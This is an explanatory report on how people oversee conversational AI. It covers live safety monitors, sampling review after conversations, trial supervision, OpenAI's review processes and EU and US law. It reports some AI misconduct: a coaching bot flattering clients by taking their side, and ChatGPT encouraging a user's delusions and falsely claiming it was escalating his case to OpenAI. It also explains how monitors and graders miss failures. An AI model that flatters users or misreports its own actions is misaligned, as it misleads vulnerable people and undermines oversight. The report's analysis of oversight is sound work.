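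Each client message goes to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply, and the other checks the message for signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. The client receives the reply only if the second model finds no safety problem. At a lower level of concern, the system asks the client whether they are safe and suggests where to find help. At a higher level, it pauses the conversation, shows the number of the national suicide and crisis line, and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether the coach can resume.

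The therapist can read the conversations and switch the coach off for any client. But the system can pause a conversation without anyone's approval, so the pause takes effect even if the therapist is asleep. Scult and colleagues do not report how often the system paused a conversation, or how soon therapists responded.

Afterwards, another model scores every conversation, and clinicians read a selection that favours safety incidents and low scores. Their reviews led to changes in the other two stages. Reviewers noticed that people who described panic-like symptoms were getting crisis resources they didn't need, because the safety model's threshold was too low. Someone who mentions a racing heart may become more anxious if the conversation suddenly pauses, or say less next time. The company adjusted the threshold, and Scult and colleagues say that needless interruptions fell without any loss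 in detecting serious problems, but they give no numbers for either.

The reviewers also found that the coach flattered people. When clients complained about a friend or relative, it tended to take the client's side instead of helping them consider their own part in the conflict. This was partly because the model adopted the client's view more when it had more of the earlier conversation in its memory. The company reduced how much of the conversation the model could use, and scores for flattery improved.

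The safety model was unlikely to catch this because it checked the client's messages for danger, and the fault was in the coach's replies. A client who hears for weeks that a friend is entirely to blame might end the friendship without ever typing anything alarming.

Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth is collaborating with it on research. They are well placed to know the system, but they also have some reason to present it favorably. Their most important omission is the safety model's miss rate, the share of people in danger whom it failed to detect. Without that rate, a low number of known incidents could mean that the model works or that nobody found its failures.

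The figure reported for the scoring model is hard to interpret. Reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the model had flagged as in those it hadn't. If it flagged one conversation in ten, it would still miss 69 per cent of the low-quality conversations, because unflagged conversations would outnumber flagged ones nine to one. The model also rated 61.9 per cent of conversations as ending with the client sounding more hopeful, but without a comparison group, this is weak evidence of what the coach contributed.

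### Trading limits

Financial markets have used a similar division of work for years, because computers send orders much faster than people could approve them. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 requires American brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks like a mistake because it has an unusual price or size or duplicates another order. People at the broker set the limits and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

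A limit can fail if no machine enforces it, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. After a faulty software update, its system sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order, the account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit that Knight had not connected to any automatic control. The firm's main risk screen sent no alerts, so people had to watch it. Senior staff saw the positions growing but didn't stop the orders in time.

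The bank's refunds need the same kind of protection, because a $100 limit on each refund wouldn't stop a faulty agent from paying $35 to a thousand people who weren't owed it. A second limit, on total refunds per hour, would stop the agent and alert a supervisor long before the loss reached $35,000.

Markets are a weaker guide to monitoring what an AI says. A computer can tell exactly whether an order exceeds a limit, because the order has a price and a quantity. Deciding whether a sentence is flattery or medical advice takes judgement, and the program that applies the rule will sometimes get it wrong. The comparison with markets therefore supports automatic limits on payments much better than it supports leaving a suicidal client to a language model.

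### Is this still human oversight?

Scult and colleagues argue that people can oversee a conversation through rules written in advance, and that this works better than having a clinician review every reply. People are bad at watching for rare errors, as Mackworth's clock test showed, so a clinician who must approve hundreds of good replies may let the one bad reply through. It makes more sense for her to write the rules and investigate the cases most likely to need her. An automated monitor can check every message the same way, at any hour, no matter how many it has already checked.

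Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can control a system without being present when it acts, and Baum and Laux count setting limits beforehand as a form of oversight. After setting limits, the clinicians at Grow Therapy also read conversations, found two faults in how the system treated real clients, and got the system changed.

The opposing view is that software has replaced the human overseer, even though the arrangement is still called human oversight. Scult and colleagues summarise the live stage in a table as "Clinicians design safety protocols; system executes". When a client is in danger, whether anyone finds out depends on whether a language model detects it. If it misses the signs, the therapist isn't notified, and the client has no reason to suspect that nobody noticed. The people who wrote the rules can't help, because they aren't following the conversation. Automated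 tests have limits too. Grow Therapy's tests cover flattery, but people reading conversations identified the coach's habit of taking the client's side, which is an argument for more human reading.

The monitor may also share the weaknesses of the system it checks. g-AMIE and the program that screens its messages run on the same Google model, so if one wrongly treats a phrase as harmless, the other could easily do the same.

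The claim that people can't keep up is also weaker than it sounds. Grow Therapy's coach had about 1,160 conversations a day. If a clinician needed five minutes to read each one, a dozen clinicians working eight-hour days could read them all, which seems possible for a company with 25,000 clinicians in its network. They would be reading after the conversations had ended, and their attention might well fade, as Scult and colleagues predict. The main obstacles would be attention and cost rather than the number of conversations.

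Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different things. The clinicians at Grow Therapy oversee the coach as a system, since they can find out how it behaves and change it. But hardly anyone oversees a particular conversation as it happens, and a client who reads that the service has "human oversight" could easily think someone does. With g-AMIE or a hold, by contrast, a person decides on each patient's plan or each large refund, though she may do it badly.

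People can also oversee a system through rules better if they know how often the rules fail. Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access applies to the person who sets a threshold as much as to the person who watches a call. Grow Therapy already runs simulated clients through the coach before each release. It could publish how many simulated clients in danger the safety model missed, and how many who were not in danger it interrupted, so that therapists could judge the threshold.

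## What can review after the conversation achieve?

Call centres have used recordings to judge their staff for decades. A reviewer listens to a few of each person's calls, scores them against a checklist and discusses the scores with that person. Verint's *Call Center Quality Monitoring* says reviewers traditionally score 1 to 3 per cent of customer interactions and discuss them a week later. Cresta's *Automated quality monitoring* gives 2 to 5 per cent and attributes the figure to the research firm Gartner. Both companies sell software that scores every call, so they have some reason to understate how much the old method covers, but their ranges are close enough to take 2 per cent as typical.

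A bank with 10,000 AI conversations a day would then review 200 of them. At five minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours of work, or a full day for two people. If 50 of the 10,000 conversations are harmful, as in the earlier example, the reviewers will see about one harmful conversation a day.

*Call Center QA Sampling*, by Voxjar, another software company, defends sampling against the complaint that 2 per cent is too little. Election polls and clinical research also rely on samples, which work because researchers choose the sample size to answer a particular question. Problems arise when people use the same sample to answer other questions.

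The bank's sample gives a good estimate of how often the agent fails. After 30 days, the reviewers have checked 6,000 conversations and found about 30 harmful ones, which puts the true rate between 0.3 and 0.7 per cent. But the sample helps almost none of the affected customers. Each day, 49 of the 50 hear nothing from the bank because nobody has reviewed their calls.

### How many reviews it takes to find a rare failure

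If a failure occurs in one conversation in 1,000, the chance that *n* random reviews all miss it is 0.999 to the power of *n*, by the same calculation as for AMIE's 100 chats. That chance falls below 5 per cent at 2,995 reviews. If each review takes five minutes, a reviewer needs about 250 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

| How often the failure occurs | Random reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at five minutes each |
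|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

The transcript of a five-minute call has about 750 words, which take a little over three minutes to read at average speed. Reading transcripts of the 2,995 calls instead of listening to them would take about 157 hours.

The table also assumes that the reviewer recognises the failure when she sees it. If she recognises only half of the failures, she needs about twice as many reviews. For example, she would probably miss the failure in the late-fee call if she had only the transcript.

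### Scoring every call

Software can now transcribe every conversation, apply the checklist with a language model and list the worst scores first, which makes rare failures much easier to find. Suppose the scorer flags 90 per cent of the conversations that contain the one-in-1,000 failure, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. About one flagged conversation in 57 then contains the failure. A reviewer who reads only flagged conversations needs about 170 reviews, or 14 hours instead of 250, for the same 95 per cent chance of finding one.

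Reviewers who read only flagged conversations will miss failures the scorer can't detect. A scorer given only transcripts would rate the late-fee call highly. The bank could review flagged conversations for years without finding a false refund promise, and its reports would show the agent improving.

So the bank still needs a random sample, but it can be small. If the reviewers spend three-quarters of their time on flagged conversations and check 50 random ones a day, they will check 3,000 random conversations in 60 days. That gives them a good chance of finding a one-in-1,000 failure that the scorer misses altogether, but about 600 customers would have encountered the failure by then.

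For errors like the missing refund, an automated check would work better than either kind of review. After the calls end, a program could go through all 10,000 conversations overnight, list every refund the agents promised, and look for each one in the payment log. Staff would see only the mismatches. The man with the late fee could have his $35 the next morning, perhaps before he noticed the error. But this works only if someone has thought of the error beforehand and the bank has a record to compare the conversations with, which it doesn't have for bad advice or tactless answers.

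### Do automated graders agree with people?

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard. Based on the consultancy's early projects, McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* estimates that manual scoring is 70 to 80 per cent accurate and that largely automated scoring could exceed 90 per cent, at less than half the cost. McKinsey sells advice on such projects, and these accuracy figures depend on who decides the correct score.

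In a 2023 test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and human experts choose the better of two chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. A grader's choice could also depend on which answer came first or which was longer. GPT-4's successors probably grade better, but choosing the better of two answers is a different task from finding one false sentence in a long and otherwise good conversation.

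Overall agreement with reviewers is a poor measure of how well an automated grader finds bad conversations. If the reviewers and the grader each flag 20 conversations out of 1,000, but only ten are on both lists, they agree on 98 per cent of conversations even though the grader has missed half of those the reviewers flagged.

The more useful number is the share of conversations people consider bad that the grader also flags. People have to read some of the conversations that the grader passed to estimate it, which is another reason to keep the random sample. Scult and colleagues don't report this share for Grow Therapy's scoring model.

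Like a live monitor, a grader may share the weaknesses of the AI it checks. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (2026) calls for continuous, independent oversight of mental health chatbots. One risk it describes is that people use the AI in a crisis instead of contacting a professional. A grader that scored each reply for warmth and accuracy could give full marks to every message in such a conversation.

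### What only shows across many conversations

Later review can compare thousands of conversations, which even the most attentive live supervisor cannot do. Suppose an update to the bank's agent doubles the number of harmful conversations from 50 to 100 a day. A supervisor who follows two calls at a time would see about two harmful ones in an eight-hour day instead of one. She would have no reason to suspect the update, since even at the old rate she would see two or more on about one day in four. A program that checked all 10,000 conversations against the payment log would show the change within a day, because random variation rarely moves a daily count of 50 by more than about 14.

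Some harm builds up over several conversations with the same person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a message can seem harmless on its own while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. A supervisor who joins for five minutes cannot see that pattern.

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found another pattern of this kind when they studied how using ChatGPT affects people. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an extract from a New York Times investigation, reports that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and that speaking to ChatGPT instead of typing made no difference. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, because unhappy people may simply use chatbots more. But anyone who judged conversations one at a time would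 miss the association.

Finding a pattern is of little use if the people who find it can't get the product changed. The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company did not adopt the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

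### A trial in which staff read everything

Dartmouth's therapy chatbot, Therabot, had much closer supervision. It talks to people by text, and the team trained it on simulated therapy sessions written by experts. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the Therabot study as the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. The trial enrolled 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, and gave 106 of them access to Therabot (Psychiatric News, 2025).

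*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports that symptoms fell significantly more among people with access to the chatbot, Therabot, than among controls at both four and eight weeks. Participants sent Therabot an average of 260 messages and used it for more than six hours.

Accounts differ on how staff supervised Therabot. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a person reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* says that Nicholas Jacobson, an investigator, personally monitored all the messages for problematic responses, which he could have done after they were sent. Review after sending is much more likely, because staff contacted participants to correct inappropriate responses, and they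 would have had nothing to correct if they had stopped those messages first.

Heinz and colleagues report 13 such corrections, for example because Therabot had given medical advice. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. An automated monitor that reads only users' messages could detect many of these safety concerns, but a person or program had to read Therabot's messages to find the 13 bad responses.

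At 260 messages each, the 106 participants sent about 27,000 messages. If Therabot answered each one once, the 13 replies that needed correcting were about one in 2,100. If the staff had read a random 2 per cent of replies, as a call centre might, they would have had only a 23 per cent chance of seeing any of the 13.

Reading every reply was manageable at this size, since 27,000 replies take about 75 hours at ten seconds each. For a million users with the same habits, it would take about 700,000 hours, and MedPath notes that this level of supervision would be hard to scale. Heinz told MedPath that no generative AI agent was ready to work on its own in mental health care. The trial shows only that people improved while using Therabot under close review. No group used it without review, so how much the reviewers contributed is unknown.

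Staff can save time by reading only the conversations that set off an alert. In the pilot in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), 8 per cent of participants triggered an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided, using criteria the team had set beforehand, that none of the participants needed to be contacted. The pilot shows that a small team can respond promptly to alerts, but it doesn't show how many people in difficulty never triggered one.

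### Chatbots that nobody watches

Millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots about their health, relationships and personal crises, and no staff member follows those conversations live. At OpenAI, automated systems scan ChatGPT conversations, and people review some of those the systems flag.

OpenAI's account from April 2026 describes how it reviews conversations for signs of violence. It uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists to look for warning signs. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversation, its context and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation or ban the user, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. The account gives no target for how quickly this should happen, except that OpenAI aims to ban a user immediately once reviewers have found a serious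 enough offence.

OpenAI first described this practice in August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post about users in mental distress. It said a small team reviewed such cases and might alert the police to an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Al-Sibai reports in Futurism that some people were angry to learn that OpenAI scanned their chats. The 2026 account still requires the threat to be imminent but describes the criteria as flexible, because someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, the means and the time.

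A separate process covers suicide and self-harm among adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that since May a user can name one adult, who has a week to accept the role. Suppose a woman has named her brother and later writes something that suggests she may be planning to kill herself:

1. An automated monitor flags the conversation.
2. ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may notify her brother, and suggests ways for her to start a conversation with him herself.
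3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation.
4. If they think the danger may be serious, her brother gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking him to check on her. He sees no part of the chat.

OpenAI says it tries to complete the review in under an hour, but it has not published how long reviews take in practice. An hour is fast for a large service but slow for somebody in immediate danger, so the second step matters a good deal, because it takes effect while she is still talking. ChatGPT may also give her a crisis line's number at that point.

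According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if the user does not receive the notice, no reviewer will see the conversation and nobody will alert the contact. Trusted contacts also does nothing for adults who never set it up, and people with nobody to name as a contact may be among those who most need help.

For teenagers, the contact is a parent. OpenAI lets parents link their account to their child's and may alert them if its systems and reviewers detect acute distress. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company added an alert for parents when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version with more parental controls, in which the company automatically places anyone its system estimates to be under 18.

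Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the newest changes, dated 30 October 2026, will let ChatGPT end a conversation by itself when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. This moves part of the response from later review into the conversation, where a program can act before a person has judged the case.

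OpenAI also said that it had made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. The number could reflect good detection, too many referrals or far too few. To tell which, an outsider would need to know at least how many conversations reviewers read, how long the reviews took and how many referrals turned out to be justified. OpenAI has promised to publish a first safety report in early 2027.

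With more review, strangers would also read more private conversations. A commentary in UnHerd (2026) notes that people try out fantasies and confessions on chatbots, "thinking out loud inside someone else's platform". If they expect a reviewer to read what they write, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, including some whom a reviewer could have helped. OpenAI's decision not to send transcripts to trusted contacts is a reasonable compromise, although the brother in the example then has to guess how serious the situation is.

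People also review conversations for reasons other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. These reviewers may see a worrying message, but their job is not to find people in danger.

### When review came late or never came

The New York Times investigation, republished in Khaleej Times, found that for much of ChatGPT's history, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Meanwhile, some users were spending weeks in conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged their delusions.

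One of them was Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness. He spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks in 2025 while talking to ChatGPT, and broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini (Fortune, 2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole conversation, which is about a million words long.

When Brooks became suspicious, ChatGPT told him that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI. Winsome Marketing, a blog, quotes it as promising to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI" and saying that people would treat the case as a serious incident. None of this was true, because ChatGPT could not start such a review. This is the same kind of error as the late-fee promise, but with far more at stake. Brooks had noticed the problem and asked for help, which most users in his position don't do,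 and the false answer gave him a reason to wait for a review that was not going to happen.

Adler also ran published classifiers over part of the conversation. In a sample of 200 messages from ChatGPT, they marked more than 85 per cent as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks. Because Adler ran the classifiers himself after the event, his result does not support Winsome Marketing's conclusion that OpenAI's safety system detected the problem and nothing happened. The result does show that an automated review could have found the conversation early, if anyone had been running one and been ready to respond.

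A review process may have too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group searching millions of ChatGPT messages and failing to keep up. If flagged conversations arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the reviewers can't consistently meet a one-hour target.

The alerts to parents also did badly in an outside test. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by an American children's charity, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts, and that no parent account received an alert about those conversations. The test triggered two alerts in total, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which adds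 that OpenAI disputes the findings and defends the way it links accounts.

We can't calculate a miss rate from two alerts for 450 prompts, because several prompts can belong to one conversation and not every prompt called for an alert. But a parent who had linked an account would surely expect to hear about an explicit discussion of suicide. Common Sense Media is concerned that the feature gives parents false confidence, and that seems right, because a parent who is waiting for an alert may ask their child fewer questions.

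### Which harms a later review can repair

How much a late review matters depends on what the person has done in the meantime. Some errors stay correctable for weeks and others for minutes:

| What the AI said | What a later reviewer can do | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| "We will refund your late fee" (no refund requested) | Reverse the harm by paying the $35 | Rarely, unless the customer was relying on the money |
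| A wrong explanation of a maths topic | Mostly reverse it by teaching the topic again | After the exam |
| Which detail an impostor got wrong in an identity check | Limit the harm by locking the account or changing the check | Once the impostor gets in |
| "You can take those two medicines together" | Limit the harm by reaching the patient | Once the patient takes them, except for getting treatment sooner |
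| Encouragement to someone thinking of suicide | Limit the harm if help arrives in time | Possibly within minutes |

When the time has passed, all that remains is to help with the consequences and stop the same thing happening to somebody else.

Which rows a review can help with depends on how soon it happens. A call centre's weekly sample is quick enough for the maths lesson and the refund, if it includes the right conversation. An overnight check of every call suits the refund better. The advice about medicines needs review within minutes or a few hours, and even the 15-minute limit for Alan's physicians could be too long. For the last row, an hour is a long time, and the best protection is what the AI and its monitor do during the conversation.

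Somebody also has to be able to reach the user afterward. A bank has its customers' phone numbers, and the Therabot team could contact every participant. A company whose chatbot works without an account may discover that the chatbot gave dangerous advice and have no way to tell the user.

Even a correction that reaches the listener doesn't fully undo a false statement. In a 1994 experiment, Johnson and Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers accepted the correction but still used the paint to explain the smoke. Corrections worked better when they supplied another explanation for the fire. A reviewer who rings a patient should therefore say both that the earlier advice was wrong and what to do instead.

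Preventing repetition, the last use of review, matters more for an AI than for a human employee. Coaching a call-centre worker who misunderstands the refund policy corrects only that worker's calls, but all of the bank's voice lines run the same software, so one fix corrects them all. If a common cause produces 50 harmful conversations a day, finding and fixing it a week sooner prevents 350 of them.

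The bank has to check that the fix works and hasn't caused a new fault. It can keep the conversations that went wrong and replay them on each new version of the agent before release. But the new version will soon say something different, and the customer's recorded answer will no longer fit. A simulated customer can respond to whatever the agent says, but its responses will be realistic only if somebody has modelled real customers well. So the reviewers should increase the random sample for a few days after each release, when errors of a kind new to the scorer are most likely.

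## What does the law require, and who is responsible when the supervisor could not act?

Few laws require anyone to listen to an AI's conversations. The most detailed rule on human oversight, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and it does not apply yet. Data-protection law covers some automated decisions, and several American states regulate chatbots that offer therapy or companionship. A bank's voice agent mostly falls outside all three, but the bank may still be held responsible for what the agent tells its customers.

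### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column below applies the list to a chatbot that judges how urgently people in a mental health crisis need help.

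| Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to | With the crisis chatbot, she would need to |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Know which kinds of message it tends to misjudge, and see its conversations |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a "low urgency" label may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what "low urgency" means and how often it is right |
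| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Raise the urgency of a case, or take it away from the chatbot |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Pause the chatbot and connect the person to a colleague |

Article 26 adds a duty for the deployer, which must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

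Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. The Act's requirement that overseers be made aware of it is modest, since the physicians in the Pakistan trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse with flawed advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act fails to adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. At the bank, for example, the deployer decides whether a supervisor has two calls on her screen or twenty.

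### Which conversations are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also have an intended use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, exam marking or sorting emergency calls.

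The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that involve conversations:

| High-risk | Not high-risk under the same heading |
|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls by urgency | Transcribing emergency calls without judging them |
| Listening to an emergency call to help the call-taker judge its severity | Booking medical appointments |
| Assessing how urgently someone in a mental health crisis needs help | Helping a customer fill in a credit application |
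| Assessing whether someone is creditworthy | Handling complaints after a loan decision |

The agent that discussed the late fee resembles the complaints system in the last row, so Article 14 would probably not cover it. For an ordinary voice agent, the Act mainly requires that callers know they are talking to an AI.

Tutoring and medicine are less clear. A chatbot that only explains fractions seems to fall outside the list, but one that also grades pupils may not. A system like AMIE, which suggests diagnoses, would probably count as a medical device.

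Under the draft guidelines, a company can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by adding a supervisor, because human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not help either, because the European Commission would still treat a voice agent as high-risk if the software company advertises it for every kind of call.

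These guidelines are drafts and are not binding. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 14 therefore won't apply to the crisis chatbot for another year.

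The Act generally exempts AI systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies update voice agents often, so whether an agent stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

### Is a stop button enough?

Article 14 requires a way to halt the system in a safe state and a way to override or reverse its output. The second requirement fits a written recommendation that is waiting for somebody's decision, but it fits speech badly, because stopping the conversation can't make the caller forget what he has heard.

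A provider could reasonably argue for a lenient reading of Article 14, under which live supervision with a stop button and quick correction is enough. The overseer's abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and the purpose of oversight includes minimising harm as well as preventing it. Remote biometric identification is the only case in which Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and two people must normally do so separately. The legislators could have required approval for other high-risk systems but did not.

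The stop button alone is unlikely to be enough, because the overseer must also be able to notice that something is wrong. If she is following another conversation when the chatbot tells a suicidal person that the case isn't urgent, she has no reason to press it. A machine tool is usually in a "safe state" once it stops moving, but a chatbot that stops replying may leave someone in danger alone. A safe stop would have to connect that person with someone who can help, so someone has to be available.

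Official guidance has not settled the question. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes setting a clear standard for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

Spain's AI agency has published a more specific but non-binding guide. AESIA (2025) generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions. It advises against fully automated action that people can only reverse later, because the effect on someone's rights may be hard to undo. It also recommends a way to switch the system off immediately, whichever arrangement the deployer chooses.

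In AESIA's two main examples, a doctor checks each dose that an insulin pump proposes, and an official checks each grant to a family. Neither example is a live conversation. A voice agent could use holds to follow the recommendation for its actions, but not for every sentence it speaks.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. But it warns that this works only if the person has enough time to react and an interface that lets them intervene.

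The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this into practical measures, including a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, records of how fast operators react, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also gives 10 per cent as an example of the share of decision logs to audit. If the bank applied that share to its 10,000 daily conversations, reviewers would need about 83 hours a day to listen to the 1,000 selected.

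The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not interpret the AI Act. Still, a company that met it would have much better evidence of effective oversight than one that could show only that it had a button.

### When talk becomes a decision

Data-protection law can apply to a conversation that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions only in certain cases, such as when the person explicitly consents or when the decision is necessary for a contract. It must usually let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

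The UK relaxed its version of the rules on automated decisions when new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from prohibiting such decisions with exceptions to permitting them with safeguards. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, according to the law firm Wiggin. The law therefore restricts a voice agent that takes medical histories more than one that discusses bank fees.

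Both systems depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. In March 2026, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Under this guidance, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the person must have real authority, understanding and the power to override the system. They must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, according to an article published by Chambers.

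A supervisor who approves every refusal without reading it does not meet that standard. A supervisor who reviews the call the next day does not meet it either, although she could provide the human intervention that a customer is entitled to request afterwards. A hold can meet the standard if the supervisor looks at the case and is free to disagree.

Organisations also can't avoid the rules simply by having a person approve what is effectively a machine's decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score.

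Most of what a voice agent says is not a decision about anyone. According to Wiggin, the ICO proposes defining "decision" broadly to include conclusions and outcomes, but the decision must still be about a person and have a significant effect. To judge significance, the ICO compares the effect on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices with the effect of a legal decision. It notes that a minor decision can be significant for a person at risk.

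| What the voice agent does | Is it a decision about the caller? | Is it significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how late fees work | No | Does not arise |
| Refuses to refund $35 | Yes | Usually not, but possibly for someone who can't afford food |
| Offers a price based on the caller's data | Yes | Possibly |
| Refuses a loan | Yes | Very likely |

The third row is uncertain because the effect depends on the product and the customer. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the ICO's draft lists dynamic pricing as a possible significant decision. Adding a few pence to a cinema ticket is unlikely to qualify, but raising the price of home insurance beyond what someone can afford might.

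These rules would not help the man with the late fee, because they govern who makes decisions, and the agent gave him false information rather than deciding against him.

### American laws on therapy and companion chatbots

Some American states have gone further in regulating the conversation itself. In September 2026, Scult and colleagues listed Illinois, Nevada and Utah among the states with laws that restrict or ban AI chatbots in mental health care. California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support.

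| State | In force since | Main rule | Does it require a live human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | AI may not provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions | Yes, in the sense that a licensed professional must provide the therapy |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not offer AI as a provider of professional mental health care | Only because the AI can't replace the professional |
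| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and the law limits advertising and the sale of users' data | No |
| California | January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a protocol for suicidal users that refers them to crisis services | No |
| New York | November 2025 | AI companions need a similar protocol and must regularly remind users that they are not human | No |

None of the five requires a person to watch an AI's conversation as it happens. Illinois comes closest to requiring human approval. A licensed professional there may use AI to help draft a treatment plan but must review and approve it, and the AI may not conduct the therapy. Utah encourages expert involvement by offering a legal defence to companies that file and follow a safety policy, which must describe, among other things, how licensed therapists helped develop and review the chatbot.

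In California and New York, a program can carry out the crisis protocol by itself, at any hour and within seconds. But the referral these laws require may be only a phone number on the screen, and no one will know if a person in despair doesn't call it.

California requires companies to publish their protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year to the state's suicide prevention office on how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports won't show how many people in danger the software failed to recognise, which Grow Therapy's account of its coach also leaves out. Users injured by a violation can also sue.

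Under the stricter laws, how a company describes its product may matter more than how well the company supervises it. Scult and colleagues describe the coach's techniques as practice and reflection between sessions rather than treatment. If a regulator accepted that description, a ban on AI therapy might not apply. Otherwise, the product might be unlawful even with close supervision by a therapist.

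Scult and colleagues describe New York as "poised to follow with stricter regulations" on AI in mental health care. The companion chatbot laws in California and New York both exempt bots that businesses use only for customer service, so neither would cover the bank's agent.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

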